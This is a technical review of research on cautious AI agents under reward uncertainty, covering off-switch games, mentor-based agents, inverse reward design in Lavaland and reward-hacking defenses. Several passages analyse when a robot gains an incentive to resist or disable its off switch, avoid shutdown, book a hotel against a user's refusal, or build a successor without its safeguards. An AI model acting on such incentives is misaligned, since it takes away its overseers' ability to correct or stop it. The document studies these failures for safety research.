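The left side is the agent's expected utility if it learns first, and the right side is its expected utility if it chooses now. Free information cannot lower the agent's expected utility, because the agent can always ignore it. The proof assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule.

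Aversion to risk or ambiguity can violate the first assumption. Neth points out that agents which focus on the worst case sometimes prefer not to learn, because they give extra weight to the possibility that the evidence will mislead them. The ticket buyer in the previous section might likewise pay not to hear whether the ball was yellow. An agent that is risk-averse only because its utility curve flattens still maximizes expected utility, so Good's result covers it. The problem arises with rules that reweight probabilities, as CVaR does. A designer who relies on the robot to ask before acting may therefore do better with a risk-neutral robot.

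### Deferring to an off switch

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, applied this reasoning to a robot that a person may want to switch off. The robot is considering an action whose utility $U$ for the person it does not know. It can act at once, switch itself off for a utility of 0, or announce the action and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off. They proved that if the person always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than the robot's best alternative. The gain is

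$$\Delta = \min\big\{\,\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)],\; \mathbb{E}[\max(-U,0)]\,\big\}$$

In the tile example, taking the detour corresponds to switching off. Crossing gains 14 over the detour if the tile is good and loses 6 if it is bad. Each is equally likely, so $\Delta$ is the smaller of 7 and 3. This is also how much reward the robot would give up to learn whether the tile is good.

The gain from asking can be very small. In one of Neth's examples, a robot assistant is deciding whether to book a hotel. The booking could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to its user, and the robot treats all values as equally likely. Booking outright is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5. If the user's reply is wrong more than about 1.2% of the time, because of a bad line or because people sometimes misreport what they want, the robot does better to book without asking. It would still be willing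 to listen, but at an error rate of 2% it would book even after the user refused, if it were free to do so.

The more serious objection is that deference ends once the agent has learned enough. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated that $\Delta$ falls to zero as the robot's uncertainty about $U$ shrinks. Once the robot is certain, waiting is optimal only if the person never makes a mistake. They also note that the person's decision is the robot's only source of information in their game. A robot with other sources could have a reason to disable the switch, learn from those sources and then decide for itself. Critics add that a robot that can foresee this has a reason to resist the switch while it is still uncertain.

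A robot that has correctly learned what the person wants no longer needs to defer, but learning this correctly requires a prior that includes the person's real preferences. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) constructed scenarios in which a programmer's errors in the reward model remove the robot's incentive to obey a shutdown command, so the off switch fails when somebody needs it. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* shows that when the robot may know things that the person does not, the optimal joint strategy sometimes has the robot avoid shutdown, even though the person is perfectly rational.

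The objection is weaker at first for an entirely new kind of hazard, because the robot has not yet had a chance to learn about it. A robot that no longer asks about grass may still have a reason to ask about lava, but only if its posterior is still wide where it has no data and the person it asks knows more about lava than it does.

### Harm that cannot be undone

Suppose the robot has to make the same trip ten times, with no discounting between trips. It assigns a 70% probability to the tile being harmless. If the tile is harmful, it is worth −10 and damages the robot so badly that it makes no further trips. An engineer will inspect the tile after the first trip and report the result.

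If the robot crosses at once, it has a 70% chance of ten returns of 6 and a 30% chance of a single return of −4, for an average of 40.8. If it takes the detour once and then acts on the report, the average is

$$2 + 0.7 \times 54 + 0.3 \times 18 = 45.2$$

The robot therefore waits, but only because a bad tile would do irreversible harm and it expects to learn more from the inspection. If a bad tile left it in working order, crossing at once would return 46.2 on average and the robot would not wait. If no inspection were coming, it would cross despite the 30% chance of ruin, because ten detours return only 20.

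Economists call the value of keeping such a choice open *quasi-option value*. They first described it for wilderness land, which nobody can restore once it has been developed. A risk-neutral planner who may later learn what the land is worth undeveloped has a reason to delay building on it.

### Repetition draws the agent in

Now suppose the tile looks worse: the robot gives it a 0.3 probability of being harmless and a 0.7 probability of being worth −10, and has nobody to ask. The short route's expected reward on a single trip is then −1, so the robot takes the detour.

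Over ten trips, the robot can try the tile once and use what it learns. If the tile is harmless, the robot crosses it every time and earns 60. If the tile is harmful, the robot earns −4 on the first trip and 2 on each of the other nine, for a total of 14. Its expected total is 27.8, compared with 20 for taking the detour every time, so it steps on a tile that it believes is probably harmful. Trying the tile on the first trip is worthwhile if the robot expects to make at least four trips.

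The robot tries the tile because it is uncertain about the penalty. One bad step would lose little reward compared with what the robot could gain by using the shortcut nine more times. A robot certain that the penalty is 7, the mean of the first robot's wide posterior, would take the detour on every trip.

If a bad tile also ends all later trips, trying it averages only

$$0.3 \times 60 + 0.7 \times (-4) = 15.2$$

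and the robot stays away. At these odds, a longer series of trips doesn't change its mind, because each further trip adds 2 to the value of always detouring and only 1.8 to the value of trying the tile. But if the chance that the tile is harmless rises to 40%, each further trip adds 2.4 to the value of trying. A robot that expects ten trips then values the attempt at 21.6 and makes it, even though it thinks it will more likely than not be destroyed. An agent maximizing CVaR at 50% would value the same attempt at −4 and refuse. Irreversibility alone protects a risk-neutral agent only while the odds are poor enough, and a long future raises the prize as well as the loss.

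Asking is better than either course. At the original odds, a truthful answer before the first trip would raise the average return to 32, not counting the penalty for asking. That is a gain of 4.2 if the robot can recover from a bad tile and 12 if it can't.

### Agents that must try everything

Designers often want a guarantee that an agent will eventually find the best policy in any environment. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) shows the danger of such a guarantee. An agent is strongly *asymptotically optimal* if, in every environment that a computer program could simulate, the value of its policy approaches the best value still attainable from its current position. This requirement is weak in one respect, because an agent stuck in a trap counts as optimal once it does as well as is possible in that trap.

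They proved that for such an agent any given event, including its own destruction, will with probability 1 either happen or become permanently inaccessible. They call an agent "incapacitated" if it can no longer reach a state of destruction by any recognizable course of action, because it has then lost so much ability. The theorem assumes that the agent never finds a way to get almost the maximum reward forever.

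The proof starts from an agent that has tried some sequence of actions $n-1$ times and then stopped trying it. A second environment could match the real one until the $n$th attempt and pay the maximum reward forever afterwards. The agent's data fit both environments equally well, so if it never makes the $n$th attempt, it is not optimal in the second. It therefore has to keep trying every sequence. If one of them has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent has less than a 0.7% chance of surviving 500 attempts.

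An agent that maximizes expected reward under a prior can stop exploring when it decides that further exploration isn't worth the lost reward. In Cohen and colleagues' example, one action always gives a reward of 1/2. Another gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, with an even chance that it never switches to 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the uncertain action at the start and returning to the safe one if it fails is worth 0.5875 per step, against 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries it at step 100 and still gets nothing, the probability that it will never give a reward rises to 102/103. Another attempt is then worth at most about 0.46, which is less than the safe action's 0.5, so the agent stops trying.

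Such an agent may miss the best policy, and its prior determines whether it stops before reaching a hazard. Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving exploration to a *mentor*, a trusted human or policy that the agent can hand a decision to.

### Golden Handcuffs

In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) combined a mentor with a pessimistic prior. They started from AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximizes expected reward under a prior over all computable environments. The prior gives more weight to environments that shorter programs can generate. Each environment in the prior produces rewards as well as observations, so the agent is uncertain about both.

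The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the prior also allows rewards down to $-L$, where $L$ is a large number. After a long run of ordinary rewards, the agent expects familiar actions to keep producing them. It would gain at most a little by acting differently, and might lose a great deal.

To see how the prior produces caution, suppose no one has yet led the robot onto red ground. The prior includes an environment that matches the real world until the robot first steps on red, then gives a reward of $-L$ forever. This environment fits everything the robot has observed, just as a reward function that penalizes lava fits observations from maps without lava. It is the opposite of the environment in the previous proof, which gives the maximum reward after one more attempt.

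If the agent gives probability $p$ to receiving $-L$ from now on, its value, measured as a discounted average reward per step, is at most

$$1 - (L+1)\,p$$

This falls to −1 when $p = 2/(L+1)$. For $L = 999$, a probability of 0.2% is enough.

A mentor takes over for one step whenever the predicted value of the best plan is −1 or lower. Mentors also take over for periods that start at random, so that the agent can learn about strategies it would not try by itself. The probability of starting a period at step $t$ is $t^{-1/3}$, and its length is $\ln t / (6(1-\gamma))$ steps. The share of actions that mentors choose goes to zero, though sometimes slowly. With $\gamma = 0.99$, after a million steps the probability of starting a period is 1% and each period lasts about 230 steps, so mentors still choose roughly 70% of the actions.

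The paper proves a result about performance and another about safety. For performance, Ebtekar and Cohen bound the agent's regret, here the amount by which its value falls short of what the best mentor could achieve from the same point. The number of steps with a shortfall above any fixed margin grows only slightly faster than $T^{2/3}$ in the first $T$ steps. The expected number of steps on which the predicted value falls to −1 or lower never exceeds

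$$\frac{L}{1-\gamma}\,\ln\frac{1}{w}$$

where $w$ is the prior probability of the true environment. This bound doesn't depend on how long the agent runs, but it doubles when $L$ doubles.

The safety result concerns unprecedented events. Let $K(E)$ be the length in bits of the shortest program that can recognize an event $E$ from the agent's history. If

$$L \ge 2^{K(E)+C}$$

for a certain constant $C$, the agent's own planning never triggers $E$ before a mentor does. The designer does not have to list the events in advance, only to make $L$ large enough for their complexity. An event that takes ten more bits to describe needs an $L$ about a thousand times as large. The protection also weakens once there are precedents. If $L$ is a thousand times larger than the condition requires, $E$ has to happen 36 times before the agent's own planning can trigger it.

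The guarantee covers good events as well as bad ones. If the mentors have never stepped on red, the agent won't be the first to do so, even if red marks a large reward. It may also be unable to outperform its best mentor. The agent is not computable, and Ebtekar and Cohen did not test an approximation of it. They also warn that it might build a successor without the handcuffs, and that a mentor might then be unable to stop the successor.

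### An attitude or a consequence of the prior

Ebtekar and Cohen's agent does not become risk-averse in the sense used here, although they write that it becomes "risk-averse to novel schemes". When no mentor is in control, it maximizes expected reward, as they stress when comparing it with other methods. If it were certain of the odds, it would choose a fair coin flip between rewards of 0 and 1 over a sure reward of 0.4, whereas an agent maximizing CVaR at 50% would take the sure reward.

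Ebtekar and Cohen describe an equivalent version of the method in which the prior's rewards run from 0 to 1 and the designer squeezes the true rewards into a narrow band just below 1. This does not amount to changing the agent's utility, because the squeeze is linear and leaves every choice between gambles with known odds unchanged. The agent's usual rewards are near the top of the range, but its utility curve does not flatten there as a risk-averse agent's would. The squeeze does change how bad the agent thinks an unfamiliar outcome could be compared with the rewards it is used to.

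The agent looks risk-averse from outside, but its caution comes from its prior. Without the negative rewards in that prior, an agent with the same objective would have no such reason to avoid red ground. The override is a separate rule that the designer adds, and the agent plans as though it would never hand over control. This rule isn't risk aversion either, because it depends only on the average predicted value.

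### Taking the worst case over world models

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an earlier design that puts the pessimism into the objective. The agent selects possible worlds in order of posterior probability, most probable first, until their total probability exceeds a fraction $\beta$. It then plans for the worst case among them.

Suppose the robot is 95% sure that the tile is harmless and assigns a 5% probability to its being worth −10. The short route averages 5.5, so a risk-neutral robot crosses. With $\beta = 0.9$, the collection contains only the harmless case, and the robot also crosses under Cohen and Hutter's rule. With $\beta = 0.97$, the collection contains both cases and the robot takes the detour. For the risk-neutral robot to take the detour with the same probabilities, the bad tile would have to be worth less than −80.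 A large $L$ makes an improbable disaster count by making it worse, whereas a large $\beta$ makes it count in full despite its low probability. The agent with a large $\beta$ is ambiguity-averse.

Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, too, can defer to a mentor. It draws a possible world and a model of the mentor at random from its posterior, and defers if the mentor's predicted value in that world exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin. It also defers when every plan has a worst-case value of 0, the lowest possible. Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's and that the probability of deferring goes to zero.

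Their safety theorem uses a copy of the real world in which reward drops to 0 forever once the event $E$ has happened. As long as this copy is in the collection, any plan that causes $E$ immediately has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent picks another plan or defers. If $w_E$ is the copy's prior probability, the agent will never be the first to cause $E$ with a probability of at least

$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{w_E}$$

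For a copy with a prior probability of one in a million, a 99% guarantee requires $\beta = 0.99999999$. The copy has to describe the whole real environment, so the bound gets worse as the environment gets more complex. Ebtekar and Cohen removed the bound's dependence on complexity. They also showed how quickly their agent's performance approaches the best mentor's, which Cohen and Hutter had not done.

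However high $\beta$ is, the pessimistic agent does not simply imitate its mentor. In one example, choosing heads gives a reward of 1, choosing tails gives a reward of 1/2, and the mentor chooses by flipping a fair coin. The agent learns to choose heads more than half the time.

### Similarity in place of a prior

These designs need a prior that includes the true environment, and calculating with such a prior is usually infeasible. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) describes an agent that doesn't need one. At each step, the agent either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff for each step is the probability of getting through it without a catastrophe, and the agent never observes this payoff. It tries to maximize the product of the payoffs. A high average is not enough, because an agent with a 99.9% chance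 of surviving each step has only a 37% chance of surviving a thousand steps.

In place of a prior, they assume that knowledge carries over between similar situations. Let $\mu(x,a)$ be the payoff of action $a$ in situation $x$, and let $m(x)$ be the mentor's action there. For some constant $k$ and all situations $x$ and $x'$,

$$\big|\mu(x, m(x)) - \mu(x, m(x'))\big| \le k\,\lVert x - x'\rVert$$

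If the current situation $x$ is close to an earlier one $x'$, doing what the mentor did in $x'$ is almost as safe as doing what the mentor would do now. This assurance weakens as the distance between $x$ and $x'$ grows.

Plaut and colleagues first proved that this assumption is not sufficient. In the worst case, an agent that asks the mentor less and less often is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor would always avoid one. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class simple enough to learn in settings where mistakes are harmless, the agent's total extra risk compared with the mentor's and the rate at which it asks both go to zero.

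*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends the approach from agents that only have to avoid catastrophe to agents that also have to earn reward. It illustrates the need for help with an agent that has two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Without further assumptions, the agent can't tell which is which, so no learning algorithm can guarantee a good result. With a mentor and the similarity assumption, both the agent's total shortfall in reward and its number of questions grow more slowly than the number of steps $T$.

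The difference may be slight in practice. The bound on the shortfall grows as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, where $T$ is the number of steps and $n$ is the number of dimensions that describe a situation. With ten dimensions and a million steps, the bound is about 530,000, ignoring constant factors.

These agents are cautious without risk aversion or reward uncertainty, since they hold no distribution over reward functions. They ask the mentor for help when a situation is too far from those in which the mentor has already shown them what to do. Their designers wrote that rule, whereas agents in some image tasks, covered in a later section, learned when to use a help action. The rule protects against a new kind of hazard only if the distance measure places that hazard far from familiar situations. If the robot's features place lava close to dirt, it will do on lava what the mentor did on dirt. The inequality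 can then hold only with a very large $k$, which makes the guarantee too weak to be useful.

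## Robots that infer the intended reward

*Inverse Reward Design*, the source of the lava story, describes how a robot can infer, without being told, that its reward function is incomplete. The robot infers this from the function the engineer wrote and the maps she wrote it for. The paper's experiments combine this inference with a planner that guards against the worst case.

### The written reward as evidence

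The inference rests on the assumption that the engineer is more likely to write a reward function that produces better behavior on the training map, judged by the reward she intends.

Let $w^*$ be the weights she intends and $\tilde w$ the weights she writes. A robot that follows $\tilde w$ on the training map takes routes with average features $\tilde\phi$. The probability that she writes $\tilde w$ is then

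$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, w^{*\top}\tilde\phi\big)}{Z(w^*)}$$

The number $\beta$ measures how good she is at writing reward functions. At zero she picks one at random, and as $\beta$ grows she becomes almost certain to pick one that produces the best behavior. $Z(w^*)$ adds up the same exponential over every function she could have written. Bayes' rule turns this around and gives the probability that a candidate $w$ is what she intended:

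$$P(w \mid \tilde w) \propto P(w)\,\frac{\exp\big(\beta\, w^\top\tilde\phi\big)}{Z(w)}$$

Suppose the training map has two routes to the target. One takes four steps, two of them on grass, and the other takes six steps on dirt. Each step gives −1, and a square of grass gives either nothing extra or a further −2. The robot assigns equal probability to these two possibilities. The engineer could write either reward function, and she writes the one that penalizes grass.

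Her function sends the robot along the dirt, for a return of −6. The other function would have sent it over the grass, for −4 if she doesn't mind grass and −8 if she does. With $\beta = 1$, an engineer who minds grass has an 88% chance of writing the penalty, and one who doesn't mind it has a 12% chance of writing it by mistake. The robot therefore now assigns a probability of 88% to her minding grass.

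The reward can also include a weight for lava. Neither route crosses any lava, so this weight doesn't affect these returns, the exponential or $Z$. The posterior for lava therefore equals the prior, provided the prior doesn't link lava's weight to that of grass. If the robot's prior allowed lava any value from −10 to 10, its posterior still does. This holds whether the engineer wrote a zero for lava, wrote some other number or left it out.

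Dividing by $Z$ prevents a candidate that adds 100 points to every route from looking $e^{100}$ times more likely than the same candidate without the bonus. It is also the slow part, since each term in the sum requires solving a planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One sums over only a random sample of the functions the engineer could have written. The other uses inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from demonstrations. The robot computes how it would have behaved on the training map under the written function, then treats that behavior as $\beta$ demonstrations by an expert.

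This model assumes that engineers' errors are unsystematic, which simplifies how real engineers behave. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Hadfield-Menell added that designers tend to choose test environments that convey what matters to them, which is evidence the robot does not use.

### Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in Lavaland, a grid world in which the robot moves one square at a time towards a target. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test map had a new layout and one new kind of terrain. It was 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass.

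In the simplest of four versions, the robot had an indicator for each terrain, including one for lava that had stayed at zero throughout training. In another, it had two sensors, each with its own indicators for grass, dirt and target. The sensors agreed in training, but on the test map the first registered lava as grass and the second registered it as target. This version models *reward hacking*, in which an agent earns the written reward in a way the designer did not want. A reward function that relies on the second sensor rewards reaching lava as if it were the target. One that relies on the first sensor fits the training map equally well, so the robot keeps both functions as candidates and heads for a square that both sensors register as target.

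The other two versions had no lava indicator. For each square, the robot received 50 numbers drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain. The engineer intended rewards of +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. In one version she fitted a linear reward function directly to the numbers, using 1,000 examples of the familiar terrains. In the other she trained a classifier to recognize those terrains and assigned the rewards to its output.

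A robot can be uncertain about lava here without having a category for it. Suppose one of the numbers represents heat and all the familiar terrains are cool. The robot could then learn almost nothing from the training map about the weight on heat, and reward functions that match on grass and dirt could differ widely on lava.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measured the share of runs in which the robot entered at least one lava square. Their robot did so less often than a literal robot that maximized the written reward. They present the shares in bar charts without exact values. The scale runs to 40% for the versions with ready-made indicators and to 80% for those without.

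The version with the classifier was by far the hardest for every robot. The classifier labels each square separately, so a single mistake can create a false target. If it mistakes one lava square in ten for the target, a map with ten lava squares has a 65% chance of containing at least one false target. The inferring robot had the added difficulty of having to use a linear function of the 50 numbers to explain behavior based on the classifier's output.

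### Planning for the worst sampled reward

The robot's worst-case planning tends to be more cautious when it samples more reward functions from its posterior. If lava is disastrous under 5% of the posterior, a sample of ten functions has a 40% chance of including at least one that makes lava disastrous, and a sample of 100 has a more than 99% chance.

The minimum can apply to the whole route or to each step separately. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared the two before their main experiment and found the step-by-step version substantially more robust. They suspect this is because the robot has only a limited sample of reward functions. Suppose a map has three unfamiliar terrains and each sampled function has an independent 50% chance of rating each terrain as bad. With ten samples, there is a 99.7% chance that every terrain gets a bad rating from at least one function, which is all the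 step-by-step planner needs. The whole-route planner needs a single function that rates all three as bad, and there is only a 74% chance that the sample includes one.

They also had to choose a reference point for the rewards, because a worst-case planner keeps to the reference behavior unless another scores higher under every candidate reward function. In their two-action example, subtracting either action's features from both makes that action the default, but doesn't change what a robot that maximizes expected reward would do.

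The inference can't determine which reference is right, because the posterior stays the same when all the features on the training map shift by a constant. Hadfield-Menell told AXRP that his first worst-case planner "totally failed" for this reason. Each sampled reward function contained an arbitrary constant, and these constants often affected which function was worst more than the terrain did. He concluded that a designer who wants a robot to act differently when it is unsure has to specify what it should do instead.

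The previous sections mentioned two possible reference points, the starting state and the behavior from training. A third compares each route with all the others, by subtracting from each candidate's score

$$c_w = \log \int \exp\big(w^\top\phi(\xi)\big)\,d\xi$$

where $\xi$ runs over the possible routes. When the routes differ clearly in value, this is close to the value of the best one. A route's score is then roughly its regret with a minus sign. For the unknown tile worth +10 or −10, crossing scores about −6 at worst and the detour about −14, so this worst-case planner walks onto the tile.

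The behavior from training worked best as a reference in Lavaland. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this is because the maps were similar, so the robot could usually find a route much like those it would have taken in training. They expect the best reference to depend on the situation.

### What kept the robot off the lava

The robot that avoided lava had both reward uncertainty and worst-case planning, while the literal robot had neither, so the experiment can't show what each contributes alone. Part of the answer can be worked out mathematically.

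A worst-case planner that has only the written reward function has no other candidates to consider, so it behaves exactly like the literal robot. A robot that has the full posterior but maximizes expected reward behaves as if lava were certain to be worth its average under the prior. Hadfield-Menell accepted in the interview that such a robot might still plan a route straight through the lava. The paper used a Gaussian prior. If its mean is 0 and the robot values dirt at +0.1 and grass at −0.2, the robot will prefer lava to grass.

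In Lavaland, the inference produces candidate reward functions that disagree about lava, and the planner avoids lava because of that disagreement. It is still unknown how often a robot with only the inference would have touched lava. In the versions with ready-made indicators, the researchers drew the written reward function at random, so the robot that followed it literally presumably avoided lava by luck in some runs.

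Hadfield-Menell told Daniel Filan on the AXRP podcast that the cautious planner is a substitute for a better prior. He argued that some failures are catastrophic and that a realistic prior would give them more weight than a Gaussian does, but that such a prior is hard to write down. Filan objected that adding weight to extreme values would not help if good and bad extremes gained equally, and Hadfield-Menell agreed that the extra weight had to be on the bad side. With such a prior, a robot could avoid lava while maximizing expected reward, as the pessimistic agents in the previous section do.

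### Mud in a simulated village

Ellis, Wigness and colleagues (2021) applied similar reasoning in *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration* to a robot that learns from a person's driving instead of a written reward. A person steered a simulated ground vehicle through part of a village, staying almost entirely on asphalt but sometimes crossing grass. That area had no mud but the test routes did, so mud was a new kind of terrain, although the robot had an indicator for it.

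The robot considered 64 reward functions, with a weight of −2, −1, 0 or 1 for each of the three terrains. After learning, it fixed each terrain's weight based on that weight's *entropy*, scaled here so that 0 means certainty and 1 means that all values are equally likely. If the entropy was at least 0.99, the robot used the lowest possible weight. Otherwise it used the average.

The researchers trained one version with a nearly uniform prior and another with an informed prior that encoded a preference among the terrains. The baseline was maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a standard method that finds a single best-fitting reward function. Each robot drove three test routes five times.

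| Method | Grass | Mud | Asphalt | Average time in mud on the three routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, uniform prior | −0.258 | −0.687 | 1.000 | 20.9%, 0%, 0% |
| Bayesian, informed prior | −0.687 | −1.253 | 1.000 | 6.2%, 0%, 0% |
| Maximum entropy baseline | −0.304 | 0.000 | 0.567 | 31.2%, 17.2%, 89.9% |

With the uniform prior, caution lengthened the robot's path on the second route by more than 60%, from 267 to 436, but on the third route its path was slightly shorter than the baseline's.

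The rule for uncertain terrain never took effect, so these results don't show that risk aversion succeeded. The entropy for mud was 0.981 with the uniform prior and 0.797 with the informed one, both below the threshold. All the weights in the table's first two rows are therefore averages, and the robots planned as risk-neutral agents would.

Most of mud's negative weight came from the range of values Ellis and colleagues allowed. The four possible weights average −0.5. The uniform prior also rules out functions that give all three terrains the same weight. Once the robot is sure that asphalt is worth 1, this lowers the average for mud to −0.6, close to the −0.687 it used. The baseline's weight for mud stayed at its starting value of 0 because nothing in the demonstrations could change it, so the baseline preferred mud to grass. Ellis and colleagues concede that a different starting value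 might also have kept a baseline robot off an unfamiliar terrain. Their experiment is good evidence that the default value for unfamiliar terrain matters, but it does not test the risk aversion the method is named for.

A lower threshold of 0.95 would have activated the rule, and the robot with the uniform prior would have given both grass and mud a weight of −2, so it would no longer have preferred one to the other. Entropy is also an odd trigger for caution. If a robot assigns equal probability to −2 and 1 and none to the values between them, the entropy is only 0.5, so the robot would use the average of −0.5. Yet this distribution has a larger variance than one spread evenly over all four values.

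More recent systems use learned uncertainty on real vehicles. Triest, Shaban and colleagues (2026), in *TravSUITE*, trained a network on off-road driving to predict a distribution of costs for each patch of ground, with a level of risk that can be adjusted when the vehicle is in use. Combined with a method for filling in parts of the map that the sensors missed, the network reduced navigation errors by 80% and increased driving speed by 5%. These figures are for the combination, so they don't show how much the risk setting contributed. The network is also trained to be pessimistic by learning a safe speed of zero for a small sample of places where the expert did not drive.

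### Unfamiliar things that are good

Worst-case planning also keeps the robot away from the unexpected pot of gold mentioned earlier, a limitation that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge. In the interview, Hadfield-Menell gave the example of a magic carpet that carries the robot straight to its target. The robot has no evidence to distinguish the carpet from lava.

The problem becomes more severe when the set of candidates is larger. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, plan for the worst among all reward functions that have a given correlation $r$ with the written one. They measure the correlation over the states and actions that a trusted reference policy visits. Let $\tilde R$ be the written reward, rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 under that policy. The best plan then maximizes

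$$r\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[\tilde R] - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) - \mathbb{E}_\pi[\tilde R]^2}$$

The term $\chi^2$ grows as the plan spends more time where the reference policy seldom goes. Suppose $r = 0.6$ and the reference policy spends 1% of its time on red ground. A new plan spends 10% of its time there, splits the rest of its time in the same proportions as the reference policy, and earns the same written reward. In the worst case, the new plan does 0.72 standard deviations worse than the reference policy. If the reference policy had spent only 0.01% of its time on red ground, the new plan could do 8.0 standard deviations worse.

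If the reference policy never visits red ground, the worst case there has no limit, because the correlation doesn't constrain rewards in places that policy never visits. The planner then avoids red ground whether it is lava or gold. Liu and colleagues also fix the mean and variance of every candidate reward under the reference policy, which gives the candidates a common zero and unit. In five test environments, their method had better worst-case returns than an earlier one that relies on a single written reward and penalizes departures from the reference policy. Their method is therefore a strong defense against reward hacking, but a robot can't use it to determine which unfamiliar things are worth approaching.

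### Asking in order to narrow the belief

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected follow-up questions to the engineer to be the main remedy. In *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, Liampas (2023) built a system that combines such questions with cautious planning. The system groups the maps the robot encounters into batches and selects the question expected to yield the most information. Each question offers several reward functions, and the engineer picks the one that works best on each map. The robot updates its posterior after each answer and carries it over to the next batch.

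With ten maps per batch, the system identified the true reward function after a single question, answered separately on all ten. An earlier method that asked all its questions about one map came close to the best performance after about 50 questions but never found the true function exactly. Using several maps helps because different maps expose different consequences of a reward function.

Liampas ran a cautious planner and an expected-reward planner on the same posterior, so any difference between them came from the planning. The best of four cautious versions subtracted the variance of each state's reward from its mean. While the posterior was still wide, it chose routes with less uncertain reward than the expected-reward planner did, but earned much less true reward. The gap in true reward closed at about the point where the expected-reward planner became optimal, because by then the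 questions had removed nearly all the uncertainty.

In another test, each batch introduced features absent from all earlier maps. The system needed about 40 updates to reach optimal performance, compared with at most 30 when all features were present from the start. During the most uncertain period, the cautious planner's routes had about half the variance of the other planner's.

The cautious planner is designed to lower variance, however, and Liampas does not report how often either planner ran into something harmful. The more extreme versions tended to stay near the start, a failure that Liampas calls "blindness to success". A heavy penalty on variance can also make a robot choose guaranteed harm. The short route over the unknown tile has a mean of 6 and a variance of 100, so subtracting the full variance gives it a score of −94. A robot with this objective would prefer a route guaranteed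 to return −90.

The answers came from a program that knew the true reward function. A person would have to judge the candidates without knowing it, which Liampas expects to be difficult from the weights alone. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a simpler judgment. A person compares the behavior of an agent trained on the written reward with that of a reference policy and says which is better. The method then corrects the written function only where it gave too much reward. The mistake has to appear in a comparison, so comparisons from maps without lava leave lava's reward as the engineer wrote it.

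## Experiments that vary uncertainty and risk attitude separately

The Lavaland experiment could not separate the effects of reward uncertainty and worst-case planning. Two later studies each varied one factor and held the other fixed. In *Learning to Be Cautious*, Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2025) gave several planners the same collection of reward models and varied how much weight each planner put on the unfavorable ones. Löhr and colleagues used a CVaR-maximizing planner throughout and varied whether it used a single estimate of the danger or a range of estimates.

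### Averaging the k worst of N

The planners in *Learning to Be Cautious* use *k-of-N optimization*. A planner draws $N$ reward functions at random from its belief, calculates the expected return of its current policy under each, and averages the $k$ lowest. It then adjusts the policy to raise that average, draws $N$ new functions and repeats. The policy it is looking for maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{R_1,\dots,R_N}\left[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} v_{(j)}(\pi)\right]$$

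where $v_{(1)} \le v_{(2)} \le \dots$ are the policy's expected returns under the $N$ draws, in ascending order.

With $k = N$, this is the ordinary average over the belief, so the planner is risk-neutral. With $k = 1$ and a large $N$, it comes close to worst-case planning. For values of $k$ in between, it approximates CVaR at level $k/N$, more closely as $N$ grows.

The unknown tile is worth +10 or −10 with equal probability, so the short route returns 16 or −4, while the detour returns 2. A 10-of-10 planner values the short route at 6 and crosses. A 5-of-10 planner values it at −1.5 and a 1-of-20 planner at almost exactly −4, so both take the detour. The 1-of-20 planner's choice still depends on the probability of a bad tile, unlike a strict worst-case planner's. It crosses if that probability is below about 6%, because then all 20 draws are often good. A risk-neutral planner crosses if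 it is below 70%.

Mohammedalamen and colleagues define caution as risk aversion in the face of epistemic uncertainty, which this report calls ambiguity aversion. If the planner knew that an action gave a reward of 0 or 1 on a fair coin flip, the action's expected reward would be 0.5 under every reward function, and even the 1-of-20 planner would choose it over a certain reward of 0.25.

### Asking for help with an unfamiliar image

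In the main experiment, the agent receives an image and chooses one of eleven actions. It trains on 60,000 images of handwritten digits. Ten of the actions stand for the digits, and each gives a reward of 1 if it matches the image and 0 if it doesn't. The eleventh always gives 0.25. The researchers call this action asking for help, but the agent receives only the reward, not the label.

They trained 2,000 neural networks to predict the reward of each action. All the networks learned from the same images, but they started from different random values and went through the examples in different orders. The planners then had to act on two kinds of image absent from training: 10,000 pictures of clothing and 20,800 letters. No digit is the right answer for these images, so they measured caution by how often a planner asked for help.

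Each network has to output some reward for "3" when the image is a boot, and the networks disagree about that reward but agree about the reward for the help action. Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021), in an earlier version of *Learning to Be Cautious*, explain that if training favors small weights at all, the weights connecting the image to the help action shrink to zero, leaving only the constant 0.25. The digit networks had no explicit penalty on large weights, so any such preference had to come from the training procedure itself.

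A planner that used one network and chose the action with the highest predicted reward asked for help on fewer than 2% of the clothing images. The 1-of-20 planner asked for help on 29% of them when it found one policy for all the images, and on 89% when it planned for each image separately.

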